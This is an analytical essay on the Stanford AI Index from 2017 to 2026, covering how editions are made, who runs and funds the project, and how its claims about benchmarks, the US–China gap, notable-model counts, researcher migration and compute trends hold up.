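# The Stanford AI Index since 2017: how it measures AI and how its trend claims held up

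## How the AI Index began and how an edition is made

The AI Index is a yearly report in which a team at Stanford University gathers data on artificial intelligence, including research papers, test scores, computing power, investment, laws and public opinion. The first edition came out at the end of 2017 and the ninth in April 2026. Each edition is named for the year it was published, but most of its data describe the year before. Recent editions open with "top takeaways", a short numbered list of claims supported by a few figures each, and most press coverage repeats these rather than drawing on the hundreds of pages that follow. The New York Times, Bloomberg, The Guardian and senior policymakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union have cited the Index, according to the *AI Index* web page of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which now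 produces the report.

The AI Index seldom forecasts anything. It reports trends, and a trend claim can fail because it described the past wrongly or because the trend did not continue. Judging either kind of failure takes some knowledge of where the numbers come from.

### A yearly count beside a hundred-year study

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the main American scientific society for AI, asked a panel of researchers to consider AI's long-term effects on society. The questions were too large for a single study, according to AI100, so Horvitz proposed a century-long programme. Stanford accepted it in 2014, and Eric and Mary Horvitz endowed it. About every five years, a standing committee recruits a panel of experts to assess the field.

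*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes how the first panel worked. Seventeen specialists brainstormed online, drafted their sections in one long day at a conference, and in September 2016 published a report on how AI might change life in a North American city by 2030. The panel reports are based on informed judgement and appear twice a decade.

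Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, thought that the public debate also needed numbers, published more often. He said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that people were "flying blind in our discussions about artificial Intelligence" and lacked the data to evaluate AI activity credibly. He assembled and headed a steering committee of four. The other members were Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. They hired Calvin LeGassick as project manager.

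Stanford's announcement compared the Index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500, but the comparison is loose. GDP is a single number calculated under agreed accounting rules, while the Index has always been a collection of different data series, such as counts of job advertisements and error rates in image recognition.

Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) sorted most of its data series into "how much" and "how good". The "how much" series covered papers, course enrolments, conference attendance, job openings and startups. The number of American AI startups had grown 14-fold since 2000, and yearly venture capital for them had grown sixfold. The "how good" series covered test results, such as the error rate of systems that label images, which had fallen from 28.5% in 2010 to below 2.5%. The team also combined papers, enrolments and venture capital into an experimental "AI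 Vibrancy Index", and asked outside experts for essays to supply the interpretation that the data lacked.

Shoham conceded at the launch that the edition was very US-centric and that its investment figures covered venture capital but not government or corporate money. VentureBeat (2017) noted that the team also acknowledged leaving out race, gender and ways to soften AI's effects on society. A year later, in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) attributed the North American skew to having too few partners elsewhere. This explanation is relevant to every later edition too, because the team can mostly measure only what others are willing to share.

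### Who has run it

The project soon moved from AI100 to its present home. The 2018 edition, managed by Zoe Bauer, came from Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative, and the 2019 edition, edited by Saurabh Mishra, came from the institute that followed. Shoham chaired the committee for both. SRI dates Perrault's role as co-chair to 2017, but the mastheads of both editions list only Shoham as chair.

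The third edition appeared in December 2019 and the fourth in March 2021, so no edition is dated 2020, but Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) covers that year. By the fourth edition, Clark and Perrault were co-directors, and Daniel Zhang was research manager and editor in chief.

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) lists Nestor Maslej as first author of the April 2024 edition. Maslej was editor in chief in 2025, under co-directors Perrault and Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025). Sha Sajadieh took over as lead and editor in chief for 2026, while Maslej stayed on as an affiliated researcher. Gil and Perrault signed that edition's opening message as co-chairs. All four members of the first committee were still on it in 2026.

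### From suppliers to headlines

An edition starts with other people's data. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) the team thanks seven organisations for supplying them:

- Epoch AI, a research group with a database of AI models
- Quid, an analytics firm that tracks investment
- the consultancy McKinsey, which surveys companies about their use of AI
- LinkedIn
- Lightcast, which collects job advertisements
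- GitHub, where programmers share code
- Zeki, which tracks technical talent

These partners supply data, and their employees are also listed as contributors to the chapters that use it. The research and development chapter lists people from Epoch AI, GitHub and Zeki, and the economy chapter lists people from Quid, LinkedIn, Lightcast and McKinsey. Readers who want to judge how reliable a figure is therefore usually have to look at the supplier's method before Stanford's.

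Sources for the same quantity can also disagree. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) counted publications with two databases, Elsevier's Scopus and Microsoft Academic Graph, and warned that each holds papers missing from the other. The 2018 edition had used two methods of identifying AI papers within Scopus alone. A jump between editions may therefore come from a new source or search term rather than a real change.

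The team then decides what to cover. In October 2019 it gathered more than 150 experts for a workshop on measurement, and in 2020 it surveyed more than 140 readers in government, industry and universities. The readers wanted more coverage of technical performance, diversity and ethics, as well as better comparisons between countries. For the 2021 edition, the staff did more of their own technical analysis, collected more diversity and ethics data, and summarised national AI strategies.

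The staff collate the data, draw the charts and write the text. They sometimes collect data too, as in a 2020 survey of AI courses at leading universities. In 2026 the staff were Sajadieh, research manager Loredana Fattorini and five affiliated or student researchers, a small group for a 423-page document. They disclosed that they had used ChatGPT and Claude to refine and copy-edit drafts. The steering committee leads the work, and many of its members contribute in their own fields, such as Russ Altman on medicine and Carla Brodley on education. Gil and Perrault contributed to every chapter.

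The last step is to condense the report into a short list of findings. The 2021 edition had nine top takeaways and the 2026 edition had fifteen, which Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a press summary, cut to twelve. *AI in 2026* (Ballon, 2026), an interview with Gil, mentions ten major findings. Qualifications tend to be lost as the findings are shortened. The seventh takeaway of 2026 puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion. The same sentence adds that private figures probably understate Chinese spending, because China also invests through government guidance funds. The headline above it gives only the American lead, and a reporter with room for one line will report the ratio without the caveat.

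The founders held back from ranking countries. In VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019), Shoham argued that any ranking was premature and that adding up a few measures to produce one would "distort things". The team instead released the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an interactive tool that lets users choose how to compare countries. It had 34 indicators in 2019 and 22 in 2021. The raw data and charts are also public, so outsiders can check many of the claims.

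### What the chapters cover

Subjects have come and gone with the editions. The page counts below follow from the two tables of contents.

| 2021 edition | Pages | 2026 edition | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and Development | 27 | Research and Development | 56 |
| Technical Performance | 39 | Technical Performance | 58 |
| The Economy | 27 | Economy | 60 |
| AI Education | 18 | Education | 35 |
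| Ethical Challenges of AI Applications | 10 | Responsible AI | 45 |
| Diversity in AI | 16 | (no chapter) | |
| AI Policy and National Strategies | 26 | Policy and Governance | 37 |
| (no chapter) | | Science | 24 |
| (no chapter) | | Medicine | 33 |
| (no chapter) | | Public Opinion | 25 |

Ethics grew the most. Its chapter was thin in 2021, partly because AI ethics lacked benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which to score systems), as one of that year's takeaways noted. Diversity no longer has its own chapter, but the research and development chapter now covers the gender gap among AI researchers. Public opinion is not an entirely new subject, since the 2019 edition had a chapter on public perception. That edition also had chapters on conferences and on autonomous vehicles and weapons, but neither subject had one in 2021.

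The team says it gave science and medicine separate chapters because of AI's "growing impact across these two domains". That is reasonable, but the science chapter also came with a new collaborator, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. A new chapter can mean that a subject has become important, or that someone now has the data and people to cover it.

### How independent it is

Stanford HAI calls the Index an independent initiative, and there is a strong case for collecting AI data independently. Much of the existing data comes from "organizations with a stake in the technology's success", according to the 2026 edition, and the leading laboratories are disclosing less than they used to. Shoham said in 2019 that the founders had set out to be "religious about the quality and objectivity of the data".

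But the committee has always included people with such a stake. Clark sat on it while at OpenAI and later as a co-founder of Anthropic, and in the second takeaway of 2026, Anthropic's best model leads its Chinese rivals by 2.7%. James Manyika was at the McKinsey Global Institute while McKinsey supplied survey data, and is now at Google. Five of the 18 people on the 2026 committee list a company among their affiliations: Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, AI21 Labs and JPMorgan Chase.

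Technology companies have also helped fund the Index. Google, Microsoft and Toutiao, a Chinese news app owned by ByteDance, helped AI100 pay for the first edition. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, a third-party wiki, lists the funders for 2026 as Google, OpenAI, Infosys, Quid, the National Science Foundation and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If that list is right, Quid both helps fund the Index and supplies its investment data.

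Quietly altering a published figure would be risky, because the data are open and many people are involved. Clark is also not listed as a contributor to any 2026 chapter, although Manyika is listed under economy and science, Shoham under research and technical performance, and Juan Carlos Niebles, of Stanford and Salesforce, under technical performance. The text doesn't seem to favour the industry either. The co-chairs write that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report, and the sixth takeaway is that responsible AI is not keeping pace with capability. A subtler concern is influence over which questions get a chapter and which numbers companies agree to share. Open data cannot settle that, because the files don't show which data were never supplied. It is fair to call the Index's authorship independent, but the word overstates the independence of its data and funding.

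### The first readers

Readers of the 2017 edition disagreed about what it showed, and two press articles took it as evidence of AI's limits. In Bloomberg View's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer* (2017), the columnist Leonid Bershidsky took it as proof that researchers were hardly closer to replicating human intelligence than they had been decades earlier. He described deep learning, the technique behind the recent gains, as brute force that depended on huge stores of data, and argued that only "entirely new approaches" could produce a machine able to take control from people. He cited the edition's own caution that a system may do brilliantly at a task and then fail once the task changes slightly. MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn't as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017) reached much the same conclusion and quoted the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge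 as saying, "There is, clearly, an AI bubble at present".

Others saw a boom in the activity counts. VentureBeat's writer described most of the graphs as pointing "up and to the right", and The Irish Times' *Trends in AI indicate steady increase in jobs research investment* led with the growth. A writer at Mother Jones found the Index "sort of disappointing"; they cared little about course enrolments and wanted more comparisons between software and people.

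Both camps were partly right, since the counts were rising and the systems of 2017 were narrow. But the evidence for the sceptics' boldest point, that machines had far less common sense than a five-year-old, was weak. Bershidsky reported this as an estimate by the Index, though he admitted it was hard to quantify. Shoham had made the same comparison to Stanford News as an expert's opinion. The comparison did not rest on a data series that later editions could extend.

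The column holds up well as a description of the machines of 2017, but not as a forecast. In the 2026 edition, the team reports that generative AI, which writes text and makes images, reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Wooldridge later chaired the panel behind AI100's report of November 2026. A talk on that report, described in Stanford HAI's *HAI Seminar The AI 100*, ends with the previous panel's predictions from 2021 and the question of why the field's insiders underestimated how much progress would come from scaling up the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

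## Benchmark scores and the claim that tests are wearing out

Most of the Index's claims about what AI can do come from benchmarks. These tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the team puts the best-known ones on a common scale. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the second chapter of the latest edition, the team divides the best model's score on each test each year by the score that people get (the human baseline) and multiplies by 100. A result of 105% means that the best model scored 5% higher than people.

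OSWorld tests AI agents on 369 tasks in ordinary computer programs. The best model completed 66.3% of the tasks and computer science students completed about 72.4%, so the model reached 92% of the human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score was 93%, which is 115% of the human experts' 81.2%.

The kind of person whose score sets the 100% line varies by test. On MMMU, which combines college-level questions with diagrams and tables, the chapter uses the best human expert, who scored 88.6%. The top model scored 88.2%. The first takeaway of the 2026 report lists multimodal reasoning among the subjects in which models "meet or exceed human baselines". The top model falls 0.4 percentage points short of that claim when compared with the best expert, though it would probably meet it when compared with an average one.

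The scale also has a ceiling, because a model can at most answer every question correctly. With a baseline of 81.2%, the GPQA curve cannot rise past 123%. Near the ceiling, yearly gains shrink however fast the models improve, and the leading systems' scores bunch together until the test can no longer be used to distinguish them, a condition the team calls saturation.

### The coding test at "near 100%"

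SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from GitHub. A model receives a description of a fault in a Python program and the code from before the repair, and must write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. According to the first takeaway in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition, performance rose "from 60% to near 100% of meeting the human baseline" in one year. The chapter itself gives the figure as "close to 100% in 2025", without the human baseline, and The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) also omitted the baseline when it repeated the jump to nearly 100 percent.

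The highest raw scores in the same chapter are only about 77%, though a reader would conclude that models now solve almost every problem. For 77% to be near 100% of the human baseline, people would have to score around 80%. The chapter gives neither a human score nor a source for one. It is also unclear what that score could be, since a human programmer wrote a repair for every problem.

The starting point also conflicts with the 2025 edition, which put the best score for 2024 at 71.7%. A baseline can't be higher than 100%, so 60% of the baseline is a raw score of at most 60%. The team must have used a lower score for 2024 the second time.

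By then the test's main sponsor, OpenAI, had withdrawn its support. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 February, seven weeks before the Index. OpenAI had created the test in 2024 by having engineers filter an older, messier set of problems. Now at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Often the hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected repairs that worked. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

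That share is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the test could measure little further improvement.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It used one model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and each could reproduce parts of the original repairs or descriptions. Gemini needed only a problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training. It has a motive to discredit the test, because it competes with the companies that were leading on it, but it faulted its own model as well. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The benchmark was a poor example for the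 first claim in the report.

### Taking companies at their word

The team takes scores from leaderboards, public repositories and the companies' own papers and blog posts. It "assumes that company-reported results are accurate." A small staff could hardly rerun every test, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, but it is in tension with the co-chairs' own warning about developers' scores.

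A model's score on SWE-bench Verified depends partly on the agent software used to run it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores at least 77.2% in the chapter's timeline of model releases and 71.4% in its chart of the test, which includes only models run with the same agent software. Both scores may be correct, but they differ by almost six points, which is more than the gap between first and sixth place in the chart.

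### The gap between American and Chinese models

The 2026 report's second takeaway is that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7%. Stanford HAI's article on the report put this under the heading "The Lead Evaporates". The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

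This percentage has no real meaning, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary and only differences between ratings matter. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, all its predictions would stay the same, but the gap would become 39 out of 464, or 8.4%. The standard formula for chess ratings gives a more useful number. A model that leads by *d* points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes, so users would prefer the American model, which leads by 39 points, about 56% of the time.

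That lead is small, but it had grown. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind the best American model, which corresponds to 50.7% of votes for the leader. The best closed model leads the best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, by 49 points, or 3.4%. The team describes this gap in a heading as having "reopened" but treats the 39-point gap as closed, and it is hard to see why two such similar gaps should be described differently.

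Arena votes also measure what users like, which is not always what is correct. The chapter warns of this and cites Singh and colleagues, who argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that companies can adapt their models to the platform. Results on other tests in the chapter are more mixed. The table shows the best American and Chinese scores in the chapter's charts, in percent.

| Test | Task | Best US | Best Chinese | US lead (points) |
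|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe Code Bench | Build a complete web application | 57.6 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| ClockBench | Read analog clocks | 50.6 | 39.4 | 11.2 |
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 63.3 | 54.5 | 8.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions on many subjects | 91.2 | 87.8 | 3.4 |
| τ-bench | Serve customers using software tools | 70.2 | 68.4 | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in code | 76.8 | 75.8 | 1.0 |
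| CorpFin | Find information in credit agreements | 67.0 | 68.3 | −1.2 |

Chinese models were level or nearly level on several tests but far behind on building a whole application. Some of these lists are short, and the one for Vibe Code Bench has only one Chinese entry. Still, "effectively closed" fairly describes users' preferences in short conversations but is too strong for performance in general.

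### The 42% error rate

The chapter also reports that benchmarks contain many mistakes, with "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations". The highest rate is for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. If that many of its questions were faulty, scores on it would be of little use.

The number comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a way to find bad questions without having experts read thousands of them. If a test measures a single ability, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too, so a question that strong models miss and weak models answer correctly is suspicious. The researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks this way and had reviewers inspect the 50 most suspicious in each. "Precision@50", the label on the axis of the Index's chart, is the share of those 50 that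 the reviewers confirmed as bad. It is not an error rate for the whole test, which in the case of GSM8K had 997 questions.

The Index also seems to have misread the figure, taking counts for percentages. Truong and colleagues print the number of bad questions beside each bar in their chart, and one question equals 2%. Reviewers confirmed that 42 of the 50 questions were bad, which is 84% and matches the "up to 84%" in the paper's summary. The Index's other rates of 9%, 23% and 31% also appear to be counts, because a whole number of questions out of 50 can't give an odd percentage.

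The share of invalid questions depends on what counts as an error. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier review that found about 5% of GSM8K invalid, counting only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. They themselves judged about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid, nearly all because of the marking software, which accepted "$7", for example, but rejected "$7.00". Fixing the errors found by the earlier review moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from last to second on GSM8K. The Index's warning about unreliable tests was justified, but its headline number is not reliable enough to quote.

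### How earlier claims held up

The 2018 edition listed Chinese–English translation among the tasks at which machines had reached human level, based on a Microsoft system's results with news stories. Two groups had already challenged this claim. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), showed professional translators whole documents instead of single sentences, and the translators clearly preferred the human versions. Toral and colleagues, in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), pointed out that some of the Chinese test text had been translated from English, which made it easier to translate. On text first written in Chinese, human translators still did better than the system. The milestone was premature, and the human baseline had depended on how the testers set up the comparison.

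The 2021 edition's claim that language systems were improving faster than the tests used to measure them has held up much better. After models saturated MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, researchers introduced a harder version, MMLU-Pro, in 2024. It initially separated models better, and two OpenAI models that had been 1 point apart on the old test were 9 points apart on the new one. But by early 2026 the top 15 models all scored at least 87% and were within about 4 points of each other. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from 2025, became too easy even faster. The best score rose from 84.6% in February 2026 to 95.8% by November, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

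A test can also stop measuring progress when scores are well below 100%. On TaxEval, a set of tax questions, the top 15 models all score between 74% and 77%. One of them, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, scores slightly higher than one version of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a year later. The Index team counts tax among the fields that "remain a great challenge" for AI. Models may not have got better at tax in that time, but they improved at almost everything else, and faults in the questions or the marking could produce the same pattern.

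The 2023 edition reported that yearly gains on many benchmarks had become marginal. This was true of the older tests, which were close to their ceilings, but it did not mean that AI progress was slowing. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,700 expert-level questions, rose from under 10% to 38.3% in one year. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, the best score rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%.

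In 2024 the Index reported that AI trailed people at competition mathematics and planning. The finding on mathematics was soon out of date. Google DeepMind's systems won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year with 28 points out of 42, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems took days to solve them. A year later Gemini Deep Think won gold with 35 points, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026).

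In April 2026 the Index described models as performing "well below humans" on tasks that require rigorous proofs. That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies it as correct.

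The planning half is harder to judge, because the 2026 chapter compares models with a conventional planning program called LAMA rather than with people. The test has 360 problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order or routing deliveries. The chapter's results add up to 205 problems solved by GPT-5 and 204 by LAMA. When the testers scrambled the descriptions to disguise the problems, LAMA still solved 204 but GPT-5 solved only 152, so GPT-5 had matched LAMA partly by relying on familiar wording.

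### "Not plateauing", and the weak spots of 2026

The first takeaway of the 2026 report begins, "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating." The results above strongly support the first sentence, and results in mathematics over the following months bore it out. The takeaway doesn't give enough evidence for the second. Showing acceleration requires comparing one year's gain with the previous year's, but the takeaway gives only one gain, on SWE-bench Verified, where progress had slowed.

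AI100, the project from which the Index grew, was more cautious in its November 2026 report. Its panel sees limits approaching for scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. This does not directly contradict the Index, since scores can keep rising by other means. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, improved its reasoning through a cheaper way of training on its own attempts. Stanford HAI also summarises the AI100 report as describing a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance", which does not suggest stagnation. If the panel is right about scaling, future gains will depend more on new methods, and a year of test scores is weak evidence about how long researchers will keep finding them.

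The 2026 edition balanced its optimism by naming three weak spots in AI, the mildest of which was computer use. In its takeaway, it reports that agents fail "roughly 1 in 3 attempts" on OSWorld but omits that the students who set the benchmark's human baseline failed more than one task in four.

On ClockBench, which tests the reading of analog clocks, people read about 90% of the clocks correctly and the best model, GPT-5.4, about half. Models' wrong answers were typically off by one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people. But GPT-5.2 had scored only 15% on the same test, so the gap was already closing quickly when the Index made it a headline. A model's performance on one task can also be a poor guide to its performance on another. Claude Opus 4.6, the leader on Arena, read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly.

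Some apparent weaknesses may only reflect old leaderboards. The HAI article lists learning from video as an area where AI lags, and the chapter's chart shows every listed model below the human score on Video-MMMU, a test based on educational videos. But the entries from the big American companies are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.2, all released in 2024, so the chart doesn't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

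The claim about robots has a different problem, because both of the figures it compares come from simulations. According to the fifth takeaway, robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in software simulations but at only 12% of household tasks, which shows "how far AI is from mastering the physical world". The chapter's highlights and the HAI article both call the latter "real household tasks", and the article gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples. The 12% comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, whose designers chose the tasks by asking people what they would like robots to do, but the winning team's system did them in a virtual home. The two tests differ mainly in length and complexity. The first uses short actions such as picking up or stacking objects, with 100 demonstrations of each, and the second uses long chores that involve moving around a house. The comparison is good evidence that long chores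 are much harder for robots than short actions, but it doesn't measure how physical robots perform in homes.

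## Counts of models and researchers, and estimates of computing power

The Index relies on counts and estimates to track who builds AI and with what resources, because test scores don't measure either. Most of its figures on models and computing power come from Epoch AI, whose staff choose by hand which models to include.

### How a model becomes notable

Epoch's database held 3,545 models in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that sets out the rules, the staff mark a model as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

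- it was the best existing model at a task of genuine interest
- it has more than 5,000 citations
- it cost over $1 million to train, or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million people use it each month
- it has equivalent historical significance
- the staff consider it at least as notable as models that qualify in other ways

The last criterion leaves a lot to judgement, and even the numerical ones are not quite fixed. Epoch AI gives the citation threshold as 1,000 on the database's own page. Its staff find new models by following news, company releases and benchmark results, and anyone may suggest one by email. The staff try to add the most prominent models within days, but others can take months.

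A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a model with authors in Beijing and California counts once for China and once for the United States. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the first chapter of the latest edition, warns that the list is "not a census of all AI models".

The criteria favour companies. A new model has had little time to collect thousands of citations, so it has to qualify mainly through cost, users or record scores, and companies have the advantage in all three. According to the edition, industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, but spending a lot of money on a model is one way to make it qualify as notable. The criteria also affect countries differently. When Epoch AI studied computing trends in Chinese models, it dropped the notability requirement because those models "have been less likely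 to be notable historically".

Late additions to the database also mean that the most recent year's count is too low at first. The 2025 edition credited the United States with 40 notable models for 2024. The next edition reported 50 for 2025 and called it a decline, so the count for 2024 must have risen above 50. Worldwide, the first release of the 2026 edition listed 95 notable models for 2025 and 98 for 2024, and described this as a fall. Ten more weeks of additions raised the 2025 total to 102. The corrected copy includes the new total but still describes a fall.

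### South Korea's three extra models

The South Korean government contributed to that correction. The 2024 edition listed no notable South Korean models, which Korean officials and researchers disputed. The 2025 edition listed one, LG AI Research's Exaone 3.5, and the 2026 edition, published on 13 April, listed five, enough for third place. The next day the science ministry presented the ranking as a success, and the minister credited state support for AI, as DigitalToday (2026) reported.

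On 23 April the ministry announced that the list had omissions and that the number of Korean models on it would rise from five to eight, after the ministry had asked for further checks. Five of the eight came from a government project to develop Korean AI models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026).

The corrected copy also changed the other countries' figures. It uses Epoch's data as of 22 April, nine days after the report came out.

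| Notable models of 2025 | First release (data of 12 February) | Corrected copy (data of 22 April) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Other places on the chart | 4 | 5 |
| All models | 95 | 102 |

The country figures rose by 18 in all, but the total rose by only 7. Epoch probably added new models and also assigned countries to some that were already on the list. In the corrected copy, the country figures add up to 107 for 102 models, so at least five of those credits appear to be double counts.

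The evidence does not establish that the ministry improved Korea's position in the table by lobbying. The order of the top three did not change. The American and Chinese counts also rose, by 18% and 17%, and there is no sign that either government had asked for this. DigitalToday (2026) lists eight Korean models, including four from LG AI Research, which the first release had already credited with four. The three additions therefore came from among Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. Nothing suggests that these models failed to meet the criteria, and Epoch says that less prominent models can be added months late.

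Still, South Korea's count rose by 60%. A ministry that checks the list can get missing models added quickly, while a country without one has to wait for Epoch's staff to notice them. In August 2026 the Korean ministry announced as an achievement that Epoch had listed new state-backed models. Some of South Korea's rise from zero to eight is surely real growth, since the state project began only in 2025, but the count can't show how much came from more people making sure that Epoch knows about Korean models.

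### Researchers "moving to" the United States

According to the seventh takeaway of the 2026 report, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. But the chart shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. If 1,000 researchers arrive and 700 leave in one year, and 950 arrive and 920 leave in a later year, net flow falls by 90%, from 300 to 30, while arrivals fall by only 5%.

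The team gives the net gain as a monthly average over twelve months. It fell from 324.6 people at the peak in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, or from about 3,900 people a year to 312. The team doesn't publish arrivals and departures separately, so the chart doesn't show which of them changed. The same data show 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, so even the peak gain was less than 2% of them.

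The supplier, Zeki, works out where people live from career information on the open web. If a profile is out of date, Zeki assumes that the person still lives in the last known country, according to the appendix to Stanford HAI's report. Somebody who moved in 2025 without updating a profile therefore counts as having stayed. This pushes recent arrivals and departures towards zero, and the net flow with them. The 80% drop in the last year, the most dramatic part of the claim, is also the part that later updates are most likely to change.

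Zeki also leaves out China. The 2025 net flows of the 21 countries on the chart add up to a gain of just four people, a near balance one would expect if Zeki counted only moves between those countries. In that case, it wouldn't count a researcher's move from Beijing to Boston, or a move back. The 89% figure doesn't measure how many researchers the United States attracts, though that number may well have fallen.

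### The 5,427 data centres

The third takeaway has a simpler problem of labelling. Its headline is that the United States hosts the most "AI data centers", with a count of 5,427, but these appear in the chapter's text and chart simply as data centres. The count comes from Cloudscene, a general directory of data centres, and almost certainly includes buildings that mostly host websites or company records.

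The rest of the ranking also makes little sense as a measure of AI. Germany has 529 data centres, Britain 523 and China 449, yet Britain produced one notable model in 2025 and China 35. The team warns that the counts ignore size, computing capacity and use, so a small server hall counts as much as a campus full of AI chips. The American lead in AI computing is probably real, but this count is poor evidence of how large it is.

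### A doubling every 3.4 months

The 2019 edition reported that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, had doubled every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months since. The team took the figure from OpenAI, whose analysis ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system.

Doubling every 3.4 months means growing about 11.5-fold a year (2^(12/3.4)). Epoch estimates that AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of 2017, took about 3.4 × 10²³ operations. Eight more years at the same rate would have multiplied that by 11.5⁸, or about 300 million, so the largest run of 2025 would have taken about 10³² operations. Epoch estimates that the largest run that year, which produced xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, so the trend overshoots by a factor of about 200,000. Even if the Grok 4 estimate were ten times too low, the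 trend would overshoot by a factor of about 20,000.

Nobody could have carried out a run of 10³² operations. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to about 17.1 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which each perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. All those chips, running at full speed on nothing else, would have needed about 200 years.

Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the record for training compute grew about 1,500-fold, which is 2.5-fold a year or a doubling every nine months. AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, so measuring from it makes the later growth look slower than it was. Epoch's own estimate for leading models is four- to fivefold a year, still far below 11.5-fold.

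The trend had stalled before the Index reported it. OpenAI's data ended in 2017, two years before the edition came out. GPT-3, released in mid-2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, about as many as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend implied about 500 times more. The claim described 2012 to 2017 reasonably well, but the Index mistakenly presented it as the rate "since 2012" without checking the most recent years.

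### The world's stock of chips

The 2026 edition reports that the combined capacity of AI chips from the major designers has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. The earlier doubling time of 3.4 months was for the largest training runs, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that growth has slowed. Companies divide their chips among many models, experiments and user requests, so total capacity can grow at a different rate from the computing power used in the largest training run.

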